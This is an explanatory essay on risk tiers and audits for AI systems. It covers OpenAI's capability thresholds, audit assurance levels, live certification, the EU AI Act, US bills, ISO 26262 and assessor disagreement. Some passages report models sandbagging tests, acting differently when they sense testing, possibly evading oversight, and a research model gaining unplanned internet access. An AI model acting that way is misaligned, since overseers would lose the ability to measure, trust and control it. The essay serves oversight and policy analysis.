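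If an assessor followed TÜV AUSTRIA's rule and rated a model by the worst consequence of any use someone might find for it, nearly every capable model would end up in the top tier, because such a model can probably help somebody break into a hospital's computers. Counting only the uses the developer intended would leave out criminal uses, which matter most here.

The models also change too quickly for an ordinary certificate to stay current. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. They point out that even an unchanged model can become riskier when its developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.

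Most certificates are issued before a product is sold, since it seldom hurts anyone while it is still in the developer's laboratory. A frontier model can do harm before it is released. Thieves could copy its weights (the trained numbers) and run it without safeguards, and the developer's own staff may use it before customers do. A check at release would have come too late for an incident described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

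### Tiers by capability

Many developers sort models by capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose policies contain capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability and the safeguards the company promises to have in place once a model has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026, Astra became the first model the company placed in the Critical tier. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit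 them without a person guiding each step.

Astra stays in this tier even when a customer uses it to write recipes, whereas the scratch sorter's tier depended on its use. OpenAI's framework assigns the tier to the model, so the company can require safeguards before release without having to predict every use.

The weakness is that the tier depends on test results. A robot arm's ability to break a wrist is obvious without testing, but OpenAI had to run evaluations to find out what Astra could do. A developer that tests less thoroughly will find fewer dangerous abilities and may assign a lower tier. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute found in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often generated statements that they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

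OpenAI also controls the scale. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. The revision was sensible, but a company that writes its own tiers can also relax them when they become expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

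A model can gain abilities during training, so OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

| Stage | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Research | Keep the model in an isolated computing environment |
| Internal deployment | Test whether the model follows its developers' intentions; monitor its behaviour closely |
| External deployment | Protect against misuse, and against a misbehaving model, at large scale |

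OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning continues. This brings the first check forward to a point where most certification schemes require nothing, but it is still a first-party check because OpenAI decides what a model must do to pass. OpenAI also says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

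### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine AI companies as well as their models. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor makes a correct finding about one part and wrongly applies it to the whole.

Auditors may find a company's best-known chatbot well controlled while its engineers use an unreleased version with fewer safeguards. The settings they audit may also differ from the ones customers get. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when a program splits the work into many innocent-looking steps. And a company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights open to theft on a poorly guarded server.

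The auditors would therefore combine a product audit with a company audit, examining the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. They would inspect the hardware to check for undisclosed models, and use interviews and decision records to judge how far to trust the documents.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can't examine all of this in a few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how dangerous the model is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

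| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Evidence | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; limited internal information | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to defeat the safeguards; documents and interviews about who is responsible | Abilities that appear only with skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
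| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; incident and decision records; staff in several departments | A repeat of some of the company's own tests; checks for sandbagging; a check that customers get the audited model | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and computing records; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
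| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | In addition, tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams; physical tests of hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Suppose a company claims that its model can't help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. At AAL-1, the auditors could report finding no evidence of this ability in three weeks of testing. They would have to take the company's word for much else, including how it trained the model. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests and ask staff whether anyone had left out bad results. At AAL-3, they could look for a more capable model that the company had never mentioned.

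One way to find it is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. Comparing gel purchases with finished implants could have exposed PIP in a similar way. A hypothetical company with 100,000 AI chips would have 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If its declared training runs and customer traffic account for 60 million, the auditors should ask about the other 12 million. Idle chips may explain the gap, but the auditors need detailed logs to be sure. Brundage and colleagues accept that such accounting is technically difficult.

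At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. One purpose of this level is to verify compliance with a possible agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

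They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't otherwise say which models need which level, although most tiered schemes begin with that step. A legislator could fill the gap by linking the two scales, for instance by requiring AAL-2 for every model that reaches a High threshold and AAL-3 for every Critical one. No company could currently satisfy the second rule, which would raise the question of whether a company with such a model should stop.

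Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already test frontier models, so they stand to gain from more auditing. Three of those organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are now taking part in a pilot inside OpenAI with the company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, a dispute procedure, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The January proposal lists staff interviews and cooling-off periods under AAL-2, so the pilot goes further in these respects than a few weeks of outside testing.

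### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues expect some of an audit's findings to go out of date within days or weeks. They therefore propose "live certification", in which a certificate states its assumptions and stops being valid when one of them no longer holds. These assumptions might include the model version, the safety settings and how customers can access the model.

Suppose auditors certify a model that can search the web but can't run programs, and the developer later lets it run programs. Under live certification, the certificate is immediately flagged or downgraded until the auditors have reviewed the change. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a certificate normally remains valid until it expires or a notified body acts.

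The auditors would check different parts of the company at different speeds:

- They would examine slow-moving matters, such as safety culture and the division of responsibility, once or twice a year.
- New training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review.
- Software would continuously monitor settings and the model's behaviour, and raise an alarm when they depart from what the auditors certified.

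This is the most convincing part of the proposal, because whether a certificate was out of date would not depend on fixed dates or the developer's own judgement. But it requires knowing which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues admit there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification, such as how large a gain in capability has to be. Financial auditors, by contrast, have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter.

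Choosing a threshold for re-assessment is difficult even with a simple score. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks when auditors certify it, and the next version solves 33. The difference could easily be chance, so a threshold of three points would cause many needless reviews. A higher threshold could miss a series of smaller gains unless the auditors compared each version with the one they certified, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. Until there is a common standard, a change plan approved in advance could set the threshold for each model, though this would work less well for abilities that nobody expected the model to gain.

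### Criticality in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. How strong that evidence has to be depends on criticality, or how much could go wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no analysis of criticality in Google DeepMind's published case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

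The six reviewers therefore made their own assessment using three factors borrowed from a scheme for cars. The case concerned severe harm, so severity was high. Exposure could also be high if Google used the model throughout the company, including in Search and Android. Controllability, meaning people's chance of preventing the harm, was uncertain because the model might get around their oversight. Together, these factors pointed to high criticality.

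The result is tentative because the reviewers had little contact with the company and didn't know exactly where it would use the model. Google DeepMind may have done an unpublished analysis. But an outsider who has to guess the tier can't tell whether the evidence is strong enough for it. A developer could solve this by stating the criticality at the start of the safety case, with reasons that a reviewer could challenge.

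### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code requires independent outside evaluators to test these models in addition to the developer's own tests, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

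A developer that follows the code must also update its report to the AI Office when a change seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The developer is the first to judge whether a change is that serious. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

In the United States, the main rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that California's choices in applying its law will affect rules elsewhere.

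In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match California's law and the EU code. It applies to models released to customers and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around human oversight. It therefore covers internal use only partly, although harm before release is one of the main reasons for treating frontier models differently. OpenAI also supports mandatory, capability-based national rules and two further California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

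Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes. The principles come from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development but wants a law with five elements:

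1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, further training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
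4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For instance, a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor.
5. The law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The first two elements would move checks earlier, to training and internal use, where SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and has set itself a 14-day wait before a new model may do research on future ones. Amodei suggests a much longer wait for the law. He argues for compulsion because a single company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behave well.

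### The leaked bill and its critics

A month earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It too requires outside evaluators, but they would not need a licence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

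According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill allows a model to be blocked only if there is an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are clearer than TÜV AUSTRIA's "many deaths", but the word "imminent" makes the threshold depend on likelihood as well as severity. A model that can break into well-protected systems may pose no imminent risk until somebody plans to use it that way, and by then it may be too late to stop the release.

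The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators'. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, which sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court must consider the harm of blocking a model but is not instructed to consider the harm of leaving it on the market. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, and Anthropic's would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

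Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws. Amodei's November call for licensed testers is also stricter than the October draft.

Critics on the other side distrust the whole project. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) favors regulation, but not on terms set by the head of the company that is winning the race. Anthropic could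 gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but that is a better reason to have someone else write the rules for auditors than to do without auditors.

The draft's most serious fault is that it doesn't require auditors to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Licensing has a drawback, however, because few people are qualified and many of them own shares in the companies they would assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting experts who own shares work as subcontractors if they disclose their holdings, but not letting them lead an audit.

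## Whether assessors agree on a system's tier

Licensing would keep out incompetent auditors, but two competent auditors can still put the same system in different tiers. A system can also get different results under two schemes, even if auditors apply both correctly.

### A film and a hiring tool

The emotion recognition in the film installation *RIOT* can be compared with software that ranks job applicants. Autischer and colleagues assigned the film's Fraunhofer ratings. The other entries follow from each scheme's rules, though the TÜV AUSTRIA levels involve some judgement.

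| Scheme | What sets the tier | Film installation | Applicant ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV AUSTRIA | Worst consequence of failure | Probably CL 2 | Probably CL 3 |
| Fraunhofer | Separate ratings on six dimensions | Medium on four, low on two | High on fairness |
| EU AI Act | A legal list of uses | High-risk | High-risk |
| Canada's directive | A sum of points | Outside its scope | Outside its scope, unless a federal department uses it |

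TÜV AUSTRIA's lowest level allows no privacy concerns, so the film is CL 2 because it uses pictures of visitors' faces. A biased ranking belongs above CL 2 because it harms identifiable applicants. Under Fraunhofer's catalogue, the film rates medium at worst because misreading a visitor's emotion only spoils the show.

The AI Act treats the two alike because Annex III lists both. Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition whether the software runs in a police station or an art gallery, as Autischer and colleagues note. The film's provider probably can't use the exemption in Article 6(3), because choosing the next scene from a visitor's expression doesn't fit any of the exempt kinds of task well.

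The Act is even stricter about the film than about the hiring tool. A notified body must assess the film until there are enough harmonised standards, while the hiring tool's provider assesses its own system. Judged by the harm involved, it is hard to justify giving a visitor who sees the wrong scene more outside protection than an applicant who loses a job.

Assessors also disagree about different things under each rule. If only the worst consequence counts, they have to decide how far-fetched an accident to consider. Someone could rate the film CL 3 because a riot scene might frighten a visitor with a weak heart. If points are added up, a single answer rarely changes the level unless the total is near a border. If the rule is a legal list, assessors don't have to estimate harm, but they disagree about what the words mean.

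### A worked ISO 26262 rating

Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers take a fault in a particular driving situation and score its severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case borrowed their factors from this kind of scheme. The definitions below follow the 2011 edition, as described in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

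| Score | Severity | Exposure: how often a driver is in the situation | Controllability: people who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Nearly everyone, without difficulty |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | 90% or more |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Once a month or more | Less than 90% |
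| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

The three scores determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives the result in a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes adding the scores as a shortcut. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A fault that totals 6 or less, or scores zero on any factor, gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

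Suppose a car waiting at a pedestrian crossing lurches forward because its motor delivers power the driver didn't request. It could kill someone (S3). Drivers wait at crossings on almost every trip (E4). Most have a foot on the brake, so an engineer estimates that 95% would stop in time (C2).

3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so the fault is ASIL C

A colleague might think that a pedestrian would probably survive at such a low speed (S2), and that drivers have someone directly in front of them only about once a month (E3). The total is then 7, which is ASIL A, and neither engineer has made an obvious mistake.

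The assigned level affects the budget. For ASIL C and D, the standard highly recommends an extra test comparing the finished code with the design model, but for A and B the test is only recommended. According to Khastgir and colleagues, the industry always tries to keep levels low to save development costs, so disagreements over levels are unlikely to be purely random.

Exposure is especially unclear. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that it can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of driving time it takes up. A commuter who spends five seconds crossing a railway line every day has high exposure by frequency but very low exposure by time. The boundary between "a few times a year" and "once a month" is also unclear.

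Automation changes the third factor because drivers become less available to step in. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) predicts that some functions will move to a higher ASIL as a result. It gives failed rear lights as an example of ASIL A and an airbag that goes off by mistake as an example of ASIL D.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns a likelihood class and a severity class into a rating. Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such tables can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a simple matrix might cover losses of up to €1 million and class likelihoods below 50% and losses below €500,000 as low. A risk that is low on both scales is rated low, and a risk that is low on one and high on the other is rated medium.

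| | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1 | 45% | €450,000 | €202,500 | Low |
| Risk 2 | 90% | €100,000 | €90,000 | Medium |

The matrix ranks risk 2 higher, although its expected loss is less than half as large.

The errors get worse when severe accidents are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Suppose likelihood *p* and loss *s*, in millions of euros, always add up to 0.75. If both are below 0.5, the rating is low and the expected loss *p* × *s* is more than 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If either is 0.5 or more, the rating is medium and the expected loss is 0.125 or less. Every medium risk therefore has a smaller expected loss than every low risk. Tossing a coin would rank these risks better. The blog Eight to Late (2009) also describes this possibility in its explanation of Cox's proof.

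ISO 26262 can produce the same kind of error. Adding scores would be sound if each step multiplied the risk by the same factor, but the steps are uneven. Imagine two potentially fatal faults that act whenever a certain situation arises:

- A driver meets the first situation 12 times a year and fails to avoid harm 15% of the time, which makes 1.8 accidents a year. The scores are S3, E3 and C3, so the fault is ASIL C.
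- A driver meets the second situation 500 times a year and fails 1% of the time, which makes 5 accidents a year. The scores are S3, E4 and C1, so the fault is ASIL B.

The second fault causes nearly three times as many accidents but gets the lower level. Tiers are only used to set how much scrutiny a system gets, so they needn't rank every risk exactly, but here the more dangerous fault would get less scrutiny.

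TÜV AUSTRIA's rule uses severity alone, so it avoids this problem and doesn't require assessors to guess probabilities. However, it ignores how many people are exposed. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1% of applicants. A firm with 100 applicants a year would wrongly reject one person, and a job platform with five million would wrongly reject 50,000, but the tool would get the same level in both cases. ISO 26262 has a similar gap, since its exposure score describes a typical driver and not the number of cars sold.

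Germany's Data Ethics Commission treated the number of people affected as part of severity. That seems the best compromise, because a developer usually knows roughly how many people will use its product long before anyone knows how often it fails.

### How far engineers' ratings differ

To test agreement, Khastgir and colleagues had twelve automotive safety practitioners from Europe and North America rate two faults in a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The practitioners worked in three groups of four and rated the same faults in four rounds. The researchers reshuffled the groups before the second and fourth rounds. Before the third, the groups received written rules for scoring severity and controllability.

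| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Three different levels | A, A and A |

In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C while the third thought it needed no ASIL. The rules helped only partly, because the groups still disagreed about severity even when all three chose ASIL A in the last round. The researchers had supplied no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure scores also varied widely.

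The study was small, and the participants had little information about the pod. By the last round they had also discussed the same two faults three times, so their agreement may be due to practice as much as to the rules. But the participants were experienced and used their industry's own standard, and they still differed widely, so assessors using newer AI schemes could too.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) reports much higher agreement. Two engineers reviewed each of 3,000 existing ISO 26262 assessments and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. However, the reviewers had trained together on difficult examples, all the cases concerned unwanted motor power, and each reviewer could see an earlier expert's answer. Independent ratings of unfamiliar systems would probably differ more.

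Wu and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The best model matched the engineers' level in 53% of cases. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly rated 41.0% of ASIL A, B and C faults as QM, up from 14.9%. These errors remove safety requirements, though newer models may do better.

### Sorting systems under the AI Act

*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the German initiative appliedAI, classified 106 systems from ten company functions under the draft texts of the AI Act. It found 19 high-risk (18%), 44 low-risk (42%), 42 unclear (40%) and one that might be prohibited. In human resources, nine out of ten were clearly high-risk, while in accounting and finance seven out of ten were unclear. A common doubt was whether software counts as a "safety component" if a backup would prevent harm when it fails.

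The 40% measures how often the classifiers were unsure, which doesn't show how often two of them disagreed. appliedAI also promotes AI in business, so it had a reason to draw attention to unclear rules. It asked "Do different people agree with each other?" but left the question to the EU institutions. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to an answer, though it also used draft texts of the Act. Only the computer scientists on its research team recognised some systems as high-risk, and only the lawyer recognised others.

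The final text seems to leave fewer cases open. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) used a vote of five language models to assess the products of 628 German start-ups, and two people then checked each result. The study couldn't classify 69 start-ups (11%), and 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) had a high-risk product. The samples are too different to show that the law became clearer. Context remained the main difficulty. For instance, software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it can become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

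The human verdict matched the models' in 89.6% of cases. The reviewers saw the models' answer first, and the institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure independent agreement. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the reviewers moved a start-up from high-risk to low-risk, and they never moved one up to high-risk. Either the models missed no high-risk start-ups, or the reviewers looked less critically at the low ratings. The institute also left out the exemption in Article 6(3). Including it would have lowered the high-risk share and probably added disputes.

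*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of a large company who classified AI systems with an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether another EU law requires an outside assessment of the product. In the observed sessions, some people misread the list of banned practices because they imagined how someone might misuse their system instead of considering its intended purpose. The study measured difficulty and confidence but did not measure whether the answers were right.

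In May 2026 the European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which include practical examples. The draft was open for comment until 23 July, and it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted it since. There appears to be no published test in which several people independently classify the same systems under the final Act, with or without the guidelines.

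### What reduces disagreement, and the cost

One promising method is to ask assessors narrow questions and calculate the tier from their answers. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people answered 21 questions about each security threat to a payment system for AI agents, without seeing the resulting severity class. The calculated class matched an earlier rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), by contrast, two assessors scored security measures directly from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in only 60% of 30 cases, though they were within one point in 96.7%. They disagreed mostly where documents described a measure but nothing proved that it was in force. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

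Precise questions take longer to answer, and assessors can still agree on a wrong result. One rule in Khastgir and colleagues' experiment rated a pod travelling at 11 to 16 km/h as easier to control than a slower one, when both were less than a second from a collision. Groups that followed the rule would have agreed on a doubtful score. Boeing and the FAA likewise shared the assumption about pilots that led to the flight-control function being misrated.

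Schnitzer and colleagues' participants opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. Only 9% looked up the expert contact, although participants rated having one very highly. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) offers 641 classified systems as precedents. Shared data can also replace guesses. For example, the German car industry has a catalogue of exposure scores for common driving situations, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). Collecting such data and keeping them current requires funding.

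ISO 26262 also tells engineers to choose the higher class when in doubt, the opposite of Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score. A cautious default settles disputes quickly but can be expensive. If all 42 unclear systems in appliedAI's 2023 sample counted as high-risk, the high-risk share would rise from 18% to 58%. The appliedAI Institute cites an estimate that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply for one product. That is far above the Commission's figure for a single system, presumably because the estimate includes the cost of setting up a quality management system.

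A second, independent team would catch more mistakes, but Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical in the car industry because of the time and staff it takes. Testing the scheme once, before it starts, would take less of both. If five assessors each classified the same 20 systems at two hours per system, the test would take 200 hours. The certifier could then rewrite the definitions that caused the most disagreement before any developer's costs depended on them.
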